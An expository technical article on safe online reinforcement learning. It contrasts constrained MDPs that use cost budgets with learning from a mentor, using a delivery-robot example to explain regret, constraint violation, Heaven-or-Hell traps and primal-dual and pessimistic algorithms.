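# Safe online learning under constraints and learning from a mentor

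## Two ways to tell a learning agent what is safe

Safe online learning is the study of agents that must learn how to act in an unfamiliar environment without doing too much harm as they learn. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results. "Online" means that the agent learns in the environment where it works, without practising elsewhere first, so any damage it does while learning is real.

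Someone has to tell a learning agent what counts as safe. One tradition uses two numbers: a cost that measures harm and a budget that limits the cost. Another teaches by example, through a mentor, which is a person or system whose actions the agent can observe or ask for. The two traditions share most of their vocabulary, which comes from a model called the Markov decision process.

### The decision problem

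In a Markov decision process, the environment is always in some state. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The move may be random, but its probabilities, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

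Much of the theory cuts time into episodes. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, $H$, and then a reset puts the environment back where it began. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it earns in an episode on average:

$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_1,a_1) + r(s_2,a_2) + \dots + r(s_H,a_H)\,\right]$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average.

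We will use one small example throughout. Each morning a delivery robot leaves its depot with a parcel and chooses between a fast route through a crowd and a slow, empty one. The fast route has a reward of 1 for prompt delivery and a cost of 1 for the risk to the crowd. The slow route has a reward and a cost of 0. Each episode is a single choice, after which the robot is back at the depot.

One more notion does a good deal of work later. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy is expected to visit each pair of state and action. With $q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write the value of a policy as a weighted sum:

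$$V_r^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)$$

Replacing the reward with a cost in the same formula gives the expected cost, so the expected reward and the expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. For the robot, the occupancy measure is two numbers, the share of mornings it takes the fast route and the share it takes the slow one.

### A budget on cost

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost $c$ for every state and action, and a budget $b$ on the expected total cost of an episode. The agent has to solve

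$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le b$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses this form, which is a standard way to model safety in control problems. A typical case is a vehicle that should reach its destination as quickly as possible without crossing the middle of the road.

If the robot has a budget of 0.3 and takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$, so its best safe policy is to choose the fast route at random with probability 0.3. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but, as Efroni and colleagues stress, a constrained one may not. Of the robot's two deterministic policies, "always fast" breaks the budget, and "always slow" is safe but earns nothing.

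"Always slow" is also a strictly safe policy, meaning that its expected cost is strictly below the budget. The largest gap between the budget and any policy's expected cost, $\max_{\pi}(b - V_c^{\pi})$, is called the Slater constant. For the robot it is 0.3. If the budget were zero, the constant would also be zero, and the learner would have no margin for even a slight error in estimating a cost.

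This kind of budget limits only the average cost. The robot can comply even though, on roughly three mornings in ten, it goes through the crowd and incurs a cost of 1, more than three times its budget. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a different constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ones. Expected total cost is among the most popular, largely because it has the same mathematical structure as reward. Stricter forms require the total cost, or the cost at every step, to stay within the limit with probability 1. With the limit still at 0.3, the robot could never take the fast route under either of these. Another form, the joint chance constraint, caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Much of what "safe" means therefore depends on the form of the constraint, before any learning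 starts. The theory of online learning in CMDPs mostly concerns constraints on expected total cost.

### A mentor to match

In imitation learning, the learner is given no reward, cost or budget. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes the setting as a Markov decision process in which demonstrations replace the reward. These demonstrations record the states the mentor encountered and the actions it took there. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) presents the strictest version, where the learner has only a sample of the mentor's trajectories, cannot request more during training, and receives no reinforcement signal.

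There are two main ways to learn from such records. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the mentor's action from the state. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward or cost function that would make the mentor's behaviour optimal, and a policy can then optimise that function. However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

The occupancy measure gives a compact statement of the goal. With $q^{m}$ for the mentor's occupancy measure and $D$ for some measure of the difference between two distributions, the learner looks for

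$$\min_{\pi} D\left(q^{\pi}, q^{m}\right)$$

Once researchers write imitation this way, the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the main design choice left is $D$.

Suppose the robot's mentor is an experienced courier who took the fast route on 30 of 100 recorded mornings. A robot that matches the record will take that route 30% of the time, which happens to be the best safe policy. But the record lists only the routes, not the cost assigned to the crowd or the budget of 0.3.

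The mentor need not be optimal either. A courier who took the fast route on 10 mornings in 100 would be well within the budget but slower than necessary, and a learner that copied the courier faithfully would be just as slow. In some settings the learner can also make a query, a request for the mentor to show what it would do in the current state. Queries change the problem a great deal because they let the learner get advice about the situation it is in.

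### Counting mistakes made along the way

Online learning scores a learner by adding up its performance over the whole run, because unsafe actions can do harm even if the learner later stops taking them. Liu, Li and Yang point out that in driving and robotics, even temporary unsafe actions can cause accidents or damage equipment. Testing only the final policy is reasonable when the learning took place in a simulator, but it is a poor measure for a robot in a real crowd.

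The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost while learning compared with a reference policy. In a CMDP the reference is the best safe policy $\pi^{*}$, and over $K$ episodes, with $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_r^{\pi^{*}} - V_r^{\pi_k}\right)$$

In work with mentors, regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the total reward the learner earned. In both cases, the usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes or steps, so the average regret goes to zero.

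A robot can have low regret even if it violates its safety constraint while learning. If it takes the fast route for 20 mornings and then settles on the 30% policy, it earns 1 a day during those mornings, while the best safe policy earns 0.3, so its regret is −14. A test of the final policy would not detect the earlier violations either. A CMDP learner therefore needs a separate score for constraint violation, the cost above budget accumulated while learning, which here is 20 × 0.7 = 14.

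There are two ways to add up violations, and they can disagree badly. The lenient way lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and the strict way counts only the excess:

$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k} - b\right)\right]_+ \quad \text{versus} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_c^{\pi_k} - b\right]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, show how misleading the lenient sum can be: a learner that alternates between overly safe and unsafe policies can have zero regret and zero violation while being unsafe every second episode. Driving with excessive care in one episode does not repair a car that hit a wall in the one before.

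If the robot goes fast on three fixed mornings in ten and slow on the other seven, the lenient violation over ten mornings is 3 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.3 = 0, and the strict one is 2.1. If it instead tosses its weighted coin every morning, the strict violation drops to zero, although on average just as many trips go through the crowd. The strict sum detects a learner that switches between policies, but it measures each policy by its expected cost, so a strict violation of zero does not guarantee that any single morning stays within the budget.

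### Heaven or Hell

All of this assumes that the learner can try things and recover. The robot can, because one trip through the crowd reveals the cost of the fast route, and the next morning it starts again from the depot. Where errors are permanent, learning by trial can fail however clever the learner is. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

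Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the argument exact with two environments. In the first, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action $b$ sends it to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. In the second, the two actions swap roles. Suppose the agent's first action is $a$ with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its average loss is at least about $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and at least about $pT$ in the second. These add up to at least about $T$, so whatever $p$ is, the agent's regret is at least about $T/2$ in one of the environments. Because this regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per step does not shrink toward zero, and the agent fails to learn in that environment.

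More exploration makes matters worse. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to achieve sublinear regret in general classes of environments, under definitions of regret that don't penalize an agent for traps it has already entered, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a related result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment. If such an agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated here means that it no longer has any lasting opportunity to destroy itself.

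*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) shows that a careful agent can learn what is safe gradually only if enough evidence arrives before the first action that would be unsafe if the agent were wrong. Evidence from that action itself comes too late. In one example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Harder commands earn more reward, but on a worn device a command $u$ uses up $\theta u^2$ of a fixed thermal reserve $d_0$, where $\theta$ measures the wear. Harder commands also make the sensor reading more informative, again in proportion to $u^2$. A controller that stays safe for a worn device can therefore collect at most $\theta d_0 / 2\sigma^2$ units of evidence, where $\sigma^2$ is the sensor noise, however long it waits. The evidence it needs before it can safely use harder commands, if the chance of a violation is to stay below $1/T^2$, grows like $2\log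 T$. On a long enough run a healthy device therefore stays underused, and regret is again proportional to $T$. Regret can grow more slowly when an informative experiment is safe and repeatable. In the paper's braking example, the hardest braking is both safe and informative, and regret grows only like $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

### What gets a learner past the problem

Every positive result in the field relies on something that is missing from Heaven or Hell. The most common assumption is that errors can be undone, so the agent can get from any state to any other. Resets also let the agent recover, as in the delivery robot example, but returning the robot to its depot does nothing for a pedestrian it has injured. A subtler approach compares the agent with the best policy *from its present state*. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since no available action does any better. None of these approaches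 works for what Plaut and colleagues call catastrophes, which are errors that no later behaviour can make up for.

Prior knowledge can also keep an agent safe. The agent may know the exact constraint, that is, which actions cause catastrophe. Knowing this is much more useful than knowing only a budget $b$. A CMDP learner usually knows $b$ but not which policies meet it, and an agent in front of Heaven and Hell gains nothing from a limit on cost if it cannot tell which action is the costly one. Or the agent may know one safe policy and explore from there. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that a learner with a known strictly safe policy can keep every episode's expected cost within the budget, with high probability, and still have sublinear regret. For the robot, that policy would be the slow route.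 The guarantee also depends on the agent being periodically reset and observing its costs, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

The remaining option is to learn from a mentor. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs only one query, in the starting state. The mentor shows its action and the agent copies it, without a cost signal, a reset or a prior list of safe actions. The agent's safety then depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor enters Hell, the agent follows, and its regret is still zero because regret is measured relative to the mentor. Kosoy therefore requires that the mentor never enter a trap and that it take the best long-run action with at least some minimum probability. The mentor's time is also limited, so the agent should ask less and less often as it learns. To do this, it has to judge when a new state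 is similar enough to an old one for the old advice to apply.

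## What a constraint says that a mentor does not, and the reverse

An agent can solve Heaven or Hell with a single query to the mentor, but a cost budget would not help it. The delivery robot, by contrast, can work out the best safe policy from a cost signal and a budget of 0.3, neither of which is in the courier's record.

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so a budget draws a flat boundary through the space of occupancy measures and permits everything on one side. For the robot, the permitted side contains every policy that takes the fast route at most 30% of the time. A mentor's policy corresponds to a single point in the same space. If the mentor is safe, that point lies on the permitted side, but the learner can't tell from it where the boundary is or which way it faces.

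### When the task changes

The permitted region does not depend on the reward. Suppose the customer moves to a house on the slow route, so the slow route now earns a reward of 1 and the fast one earns nothing. A robot that knows the cost and the budget solves the new problem under the old limit and stays out of the crowd. If it copies the courier instead, it still goes through the crowd on 30% of mornings, even though it earns nothing by doing so.

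Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, tested this in a driving simulator. Their mentors turned left or right at an intersection, and the learner then had to drive straight on. A learner that used the CoCoRL algorithm to infer the mentors' shared constraints stayed safe. An imitator with only left and right turns to copy did much worse at the new task. When the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive, imitation also became unsafe. The imitator had the mentors' exact policies, so copying errors did not cause these failures.

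A constraint limits what a policy may do but doesn't show how to act well within that limit. In CoCoRL, when the permitted region was small, the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy inside it, and the car fell back on a controller that waits before the intersection. Like "always slow", that controller is safe but earns no reward, so part of CoCoRL's safety record came from the car waiting.

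Finding a permitted policy can be hard even for a learner that knows exactly how the environment works. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). If there is a single cost and the policy may act at random, a computer can efficiently determine whether any permitted policy exists. Engineers may prefer a deterministic policy, since random decisions are hard to defend. But deciding whether a deterministic policy can satisfy a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

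A mentor supplies a working policy from the start, and the mentor's behaviour can reflect hazards that nobody has written down. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) is about settings where experts cannot state the constraints they follow. For example, a courier may avoid a steep ramp in wet weather without thinking of this as a rule. A robot that copies the courier will avoid the ramp too, whereas one that relies on a cost function may well go down it if the function leaves out the ramp.

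### Three explanations for one courier

The courier's 30 fast trips in 100 have at least three explanations. The budget may be 0.3, and the courier uses all of it. Or the budget may be 0.9 and the courier is cautious, in which case a robot that copies the courier gives up a reward of 0.6 every morning for safety that the constraint doesn't require. Or there may be no constraint, and the courier chooses a route on a whim. A longer record would not show which explanation is right, because the courier would behave identically under all three.

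Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is difficult to tell whether a mentor is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or both. They therefore assume that the learner already knows the reward and that the mentor is close to optimal. If the robot knows that the courier earns 1 for a fast trip and behaves optimally, a rate of 30% can only mean a budget of 0.3. Without the assumption that the courier is optimal, a budget of 0.9 is possible again. Even under both assumptions, the units remain arbitrary, since doubling both the cost and the budget changes nothing. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) still assumes a known reward and lists this among its limitations.

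Lindner and colleagues prove that if a learner knows only that its mentors are safe, it can be sure only that the demonstrated policies and mixtures of them are safe. Any other policy breaks some possible constraint that all the mentors satisfy. With one courier, the robot can therefore be sure only of the 30% policy. Even "always slow" might be dangerous, because the slow route might pass a school and the courier might be limiting that route to 70% of mornings for that reason. If a second safe courier had a rate of 10%, the robot could be sure of every rate between 10% and 30%.

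A mentor's caution also depends on both the hazard and the means of avoiding it. A driver brakes well before a wall because a car that is too close and too fast will hit it whatever the driver does next. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. In the driving example, those states depend on the brakes as well as the wall, so a constraint learned from one car is wrong for a car with different brakes.

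### Why a reward cannot replace the budget

A constraint cannot always be replaced by a penalty in the reward. The usual attempt to return to an ordinary Markov decision process maximises $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. For the robot, the fast route is then worth $1 - \lambda$ and the slow route 0, so it always goes fast if $\lambda < 1$, always goes slow if $\lambda > 1$, and has no preference if $\lambda = 1$. No value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the fast route 30% of the time.

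No other reward does better. Let the fast route be worth $x$ and the slow route $y$. A robot that goes fast with probability $p$ expects

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = y + p\,(x-y)$$

If $x > y$, only $p = 1$ is optimal, and if $x < y$, only $p = 0$ is. So $p = 0.3$ is optimal only if $x = y$, but then every $p$ is optimal, including "always fast" ($p = 1$), whose cost of 1 exceeds the budget of 0.3.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the set of all rewards that make a mentor optimal is called the feasible reward set (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026). For the 30% courier, every reward in this set also makes "always fast" optimal. Lindner and colleagues state the general proposition that in some CMDPs, any reward inferred from an optimal mentor also makes some unsafe policy optimal. This happens because a CMDP, unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, may have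 no deterministic optimal policy.

Their own example has two actions, each with its own cost of 1 and its own budget of one half, so the only safe policy is to toss a fair coin. The inferred reward must again be the same for both actions. An ordinary solver that returns a deterministic policy will always break one of the budgets, whereas in the robot example it might happen to return "always slow".

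Maximising $r - \lambda c$ does not guarantee a safe policy, even when $\lambda$ has its optimal value. The best safe policy maximises this penalised reward, but so do some policies that exceed the limit on $c$. Szepesvári explains the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, including "always rock", which is a terrible strategy once the opponent can respond.

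The trouble also arises beyond toy problems with a single choice. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. A deterministic policy picks the same region every time the agent leaves the base and neglects the other. Tossing a fair coin at each choice meets every requirement, but no fixed weighting of the rewards for the three places can ensure that the agent learns to do this.

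In all these cases a *fixed* reward on the *original* states fails, but a richer state can avoid the problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the reward weights while the agent works, raising the reward for a region it has neglected, and they let the policy depend on the current weights. The agent's long-run behaviour then meets the requirements with probability 1 and comes close to the best possible reward, although no single policy it uses along the way has to be good by itself. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises every trajectory that exceeds the limit. A large enough penalty guarantees that the optimal policy is also safe on average. For the robot, though, such a penalty produces the "always slow" policy again.

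*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) puts constrained problems and learning from a mentor in one class, where the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and action. In general, a fixed reward cannot express such a goal. For example, an agent that has to match a courier who goes fast on 30% of trips needs to know how often it has gone fast, and a reward for single trips doesn't include that information.

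### Two couriers and one penalty

A single penalty can fail to capture what several mentors have in common. Suppose two couriers share the budget of 0.3, but one earns 1 for a fast trip and the other earns 0.5. Both do best by going fast on 30% of mornings. To make that rate optimal, the penalty on the fast route must be exactly 1 for the first courier and exactly 0.5 for the second. With a penalty of 0.5, the better-paid courier would always go fast, and with a penalty of 1, the other never would. No single penalty explains both couriers' behavior, even if the learner knows what each earns, while a single budget does. Lindner and colleagues prove this in their other proposition about inferred rewards.

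A penalty that fits one task is unreliable in the next. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two paths. One earns 2 but crosses an unsafe state, the other earns 1, and the mentor takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe state explains this choice, because 2 − 1.1 is less than 1. If the rewards change slightly, to 2.1 and 0.9, the unsafe path is worth 1.0 after the penalty, which is more than 0.9, so the agent takes it. An inferred rule that forbids the unsafe state would still keep the agent on the safe path.

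Yue and colleagues also found that inferred penalties led to unsafe policies when the environment changed, while inferred hard constraints did not. They tested this in four grid worlds by raising the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and making the agent's movements more random. The safety guarantee for hard constraints covers only states that are off limits in both the old and the new environment. With a budget above zero, an inferred cost still works better than a penalty when rewards change, but it no longer ensures safety.

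A mentor's behaviour can mislead in a similar way when the starting conditions change. An ordinary Markov decision process has one policy that is optimal from every starting state, but *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example of a small CMDP where the optimal policy depends on how often episodes start in each state. Suppose the crowd stays at home when it rains, on half of all mornings, so the fast route costs nothing on those days. The courier can then go fast on 60% of dry mornings and still have an expected cost of 0.3. If the robot copies this rate but works only in the dry season, its expected cost is 0.6, twice the budget, even though its mentor was safe.

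### Grades of safety

So far "safe" has mostly meant that expected cost stays within a budget. Papers on safe learning also use the word for a limit that holds at every step and for a cap on the total probability of catastrophe, which are much stronger guarantees.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how a limit on actual damage differs from a limit on expected damage. Each time an agent goes left, it gains a reward of 1 and suffers damage of 1. The episode ends when it goes right. If damage may never exceed 5, the agent should go left exactly five times. If only *expected* damage must stay within 5, it can earn the same reward on average by going left with probability 5/6 at every step, but it then suffers more than 5 damage in a third of episodes and 10 or more in about one in six.

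A limit on the average is defensible because a hard limit may be too strict. Gaurav and colleagues point out that the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero in an environment with randomness. Where a hard limit on total cost is feasible, Wachi and colleagues show how to turn it into a limit at every step: the agent tracks its remaining budget and never takes an action that would exceed it. They also find that methods with per-step limits are typically designed for safety during training, while methods that limit expected total cost usually guarantee safety only after learning has converged. For an online learner, this difference in timing may matter more than the choice of limit.

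A budget on expected cost can also bound the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. That chance is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a budget of 0.01 on those steps keeps it to at most 1%. But this budget can be much stricter than a direct 1% limit on the chance. A drone that strays into a forbidden zone on 1% of flights and stays there for 50 steps each time has 0.5 expected unsafe steps per flight, so it meets the 1% limit but exceeds the budget fiftyfold.

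Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend a training method to handle the probability limit directly. In their experiments, however, they used a smoothed and discounted cost because it worked better, although it may allow the limit to be breached slightly. They trained the controllers in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

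Each of these limits applies to a single episode, but a catastrophe ends the whole run. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per episode becomes a 63% chance of at least one over 1,000 episodes. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and score the agent on the product. Sublinear regret is too weak for this purpose because the average risk per step can shrink to zero while the chance of at least one catastrophe approaches 100%.

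In principle, a constraint can express any of these grades, as long as someone can write down the cost and the agent can learn it. Total probability of catastrophe is the hard one to learn, because an agent can observe whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was, and it has no example to learn from until one has already happened.

A mentor's record doesn't specify how strict a safety guarantee the learner must meet. A learner that matches the mentor's occupancy measure exactly also matches the mentor's expected cost for every possible cost function, including those nobody has thought of. But it may still fail stricter guarantees, such as a limit on each day's cost. Suppose a courier makes two deliveries a day and always sends exactly one of them through the crowd, chosen at random. If the state doesn't record the earlier choice, a robot that tosses a fair coin for each delivery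 has the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost of 1 trip through the crowd per day. However, the robot goes through the crowd twice on a quarter of days, which the courier never does.

Querying a mentor can do more, because the mentor responds to the agent's actual situation. In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent that asks for help can bring its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe ever closer to the mentor's without observing any cost.

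### When the mentor is unsafe

Staying close to the mentor is reassuring only if the mentor is careful. Suppose the courier goes fast on half of all mornings and the budget is still 0.3. A faithful copy has an expected cost of 0.5, which exceeds the budget, but it has no regret, like an agent that follows its mentor into Hell. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains that the imitator incurs the same cost as the expert because it takes costly actions equally often.

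Inferring a constraint does not remove the problem. If this reckless courier joins the two safe ones, whose rates are 10% and 30%, a learner that assumes all three are safe will accept any rate up to 50%. Lindner and colleagues say that assuming safe demonstrations is a main limitation of their method.

A learner that has a cost signal and a budget can check whether its mentor stays within it. If the courier's recorded trips have an average cost of 0.5 and the budget is 0.3, the learner can tell that the courier exceeds the budget without taking a trip itself. A single morning over the limit rules out the courier as a model to imitate if the limit must hold every time, but it doesn't count against the courier if the budget applies to expected cost and the courier's average is low enough.

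## Learning under a stated constraint

A learner with a cost signal and a budget must find the best policy the budget allows. An online learner must also learn the costs of its actions, which it can do only by taking them. Algorithms for this harder problem build on methods for agents that already know their environment.

### A price on cost

In a known environment, solving a linear programme gives the best safe policy, because reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. The programme maximises reward over occupancy measures, subject to the budget and to constraints that make arrivals in each state match departures. It has a variable for every combination of state, action and step, and Efroni and colleagues expect solving it to require a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many states.

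Most practical algorithms put a price on cost instead. They work with a function called the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\left(V_c^{\pi} - b\right)$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price, and they repeat two steps. First the learner improves its policy for the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. This step has no constraint in it, so the usual methods for Markov decision processes work. Then the learner adjusts the price:

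$$\lambda_{k+1} = \left[\lambda_k + \eta\left(V_c^{\pi_k} - b\right)\right]_+$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises after an episode over budget, falls after one under budget, and never drops below zero. This is the primal-dual method, named after the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). Efroni and colleagues describe it as a game between the two. In a CMDP, the value of the game at equilibrium equals the reward of the best safe policy.

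No fixed price makes the robot go fast on 30% of mornings, but a moving price does so on average. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the robot chooses whichever route is better at the current price, with ties going to the slow one. At price $\lambda$, the fast route is worth $1 - \lambda$. The price starts at zero, so the robot goes fast, and the price rises by 0.07 each morning. After 15 mornings it reaches 1.05 and the robot switches to the slow route, which lowers the price by 0.03 each morning. From then on the robot repeats a ten-morning pattern with exactly three fast trips. Its average behaviour matches the best safe policy, but on any given morning its policy is either "always fast" or "always slow".

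The Lagrange multiplier hovers around 1 because its optimal value is at most the reward the agent would give up by switching to a strictly safe policy, divided by the margin that policy leaves under the budget. "Always slow" gives up 0.3 and leaves a margin of 0.3, so the bound is 1. Since an episode's reward is at most $H$, the optimal multiplier never exceeds $H/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant. If $\zeta$ is tiny, the multiplier may have to be very large, which is one reason the Slater constant appears in so many of the bounds below.

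### Exploring on optimistic estimates

A learner in an unknown environment must estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Efroni and colleagues average the agent's observations for each state, action and step, and attach a margin of error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. The agent then plans as if every unknown quantity were as favourable as the data allow, with rewards at the top of their range and costs at the bottom.

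This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle of exploration. A rarely tried action looks attractive, so the agent tries it and finds out whether it is good. In a constrained problem, optimism also means underestimating costs, which ensures that the learner doesn't rule out the best safe policy. That policy often spends the whole budget, so overestimating its cost even slightly would make it look unsafe.

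The drawback is that the list also includes unsafe policies. Suppose the robot's margin of error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ (real margins include constants and logarithms) and it starts with no information about the crowd. On the first morning the fast route might have zero cost, so the robot takes it. After 4 fast trips its optimistic estimate of the cost is 0.5, so the budget of 0.3 seems to allow the fast route on 60% of mornings. After 100 fast trips the estimate is 0.9, and the allowed share falls to 33%. The excess over the budget shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and since $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is about $2\sqrt{n}$, the total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$.

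Efroni and colleagues prove this in general for four algorithms. For the most basic, OptCMDP, regret and violation over $K$ episodes are both, with high probability, at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(H^2\sqrt{S^3 A K}\right)$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The tilde hides logarithms, and the formula leaves out terms that don't grow with $K$. Four times as many episodes bring twice the violation, so the average violation per episode halves. That is sublinear, but it isn't small. Over 10,000 episodes $\sqrt{K}$ is 100, before the horizon and the number of states multiply it.

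Two of the four algorithms solve a linear programme in every episode, and the other two adjust a penalty on constraint violations. The penalty-based algorithms need much less computation, but their bounds cover only the lenient sum of violations, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

### Safe from the first episode

If optimism about costs causes violations, the obvious remedy is pessimism about costs. OptPess-LP, an algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, combines this pessimism with optimism about rewards. The learner starts with the budget, a strictly safe policy $\pi^0$, that policy's expected cost $c^0$, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. Each episode then goes as follows.

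1. The learner averages the rewards, costs and transitions it has seen so far. For each state, action and step it computes a margin of error $\beta = \sqrt{Z/n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits and $Z$ is a logarithmic term that grows as $\delta$ shrinks.
2. It raises every estimated reward by a large multiple of $\beta$.
3. It raises every estimated cost by $(1 + HS)\beta$. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The $HS$ covers the transitions, because each of $S$ probabilities may be off by $\beta$, and ending up in a different state can change the remaining cost by at most $H$.
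4. It works out the expected cost of $\pi^0$ from the raised costs. If the result is at least $(b + c^0)/2$, halfway between the safe policy's true cost and the budget, the learner may use only $\pi^0$. Otherwise it may use any policy whose raised cost is within the budget.
5. A linear programme picks the allowed policy with the highest raised reward. The learner follows it for one episode and records what happens.

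Step 4 tests $\pi^0$ even though the learner knows it is safe. Early on, the margins of error are so wide that even $\pi^0$ looks too costly, and there may be no policy that passes. Repeating $\pi^0$ narrows the margins along the paths it takes. Once its raised cost is below the halfway mark, policies close to $\pi^0$ also pass, so the learner can start to move away from it.

For the robot, $\pi^0$ is "always slow", $c^0$ is 0 and the halfway mark is 0.15. Take the simple margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ again, with no estimate above 1. The robot takes the slow route for 45 mornings, until the margin falls below 0.15. It has never tried the fast route and must assume that it costs 1. Even so, it can now go fast with probability 0.18, because

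$$0.18 \times 1 + 0.82 \times 0.149 \approx 0.30$$

After 400 slow mornings the allowed probability is 0.26, and it rises gradually toward 0.3 without exceeding it. The optimistic robot approached the same policy from above 0.3, which is unsafe.

The margins in the actual proof make the wait much longer. For 10,000 mornings and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas keep the robot on the slow route for about 2,800 mornings, or more than seven years, before its first fast trip. Efroni and colleagues make a related complaint about conservative exploration, where an agent must always do about as well as a baseline policy. They say the theory is strong, but the algorithms are too cautious to perform well in practice.

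In return, the learner keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and its regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3}{b-c^0}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(b-c^0)^2,\; b-c^0\}}\right)$$

The first term is OptCMDP's bound multiplied by $H/(b-c^0)$, the factor by which requiring zero violation increases the long-run regret bound. The second term is the reward lost while the learner is confined to $\pi^0$, and it doesn't grow with $K$ apart from logarithmic factors.

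The gap $b - c^0$ limits how much the learner can experiment. "Always slow" has a cost of 0, so the robot could try an unknown route that might have a cost of 1 on up to 30% of mornings. If its safe policy already had a cost of 0.29, it could try the new route with probability at most 0.01/0.71, or about one morning in 71. The gap also determines the size of the reward bonus in step 2. With raised costs, the best safe policy usually looks unsafe and is ruled out, so the learner has to inflate the rewards of the remaining policies enough to make up for its absence. A smaller gap requires more inflation, so the learner spends longer trying policies whose rewards it has overestimated.

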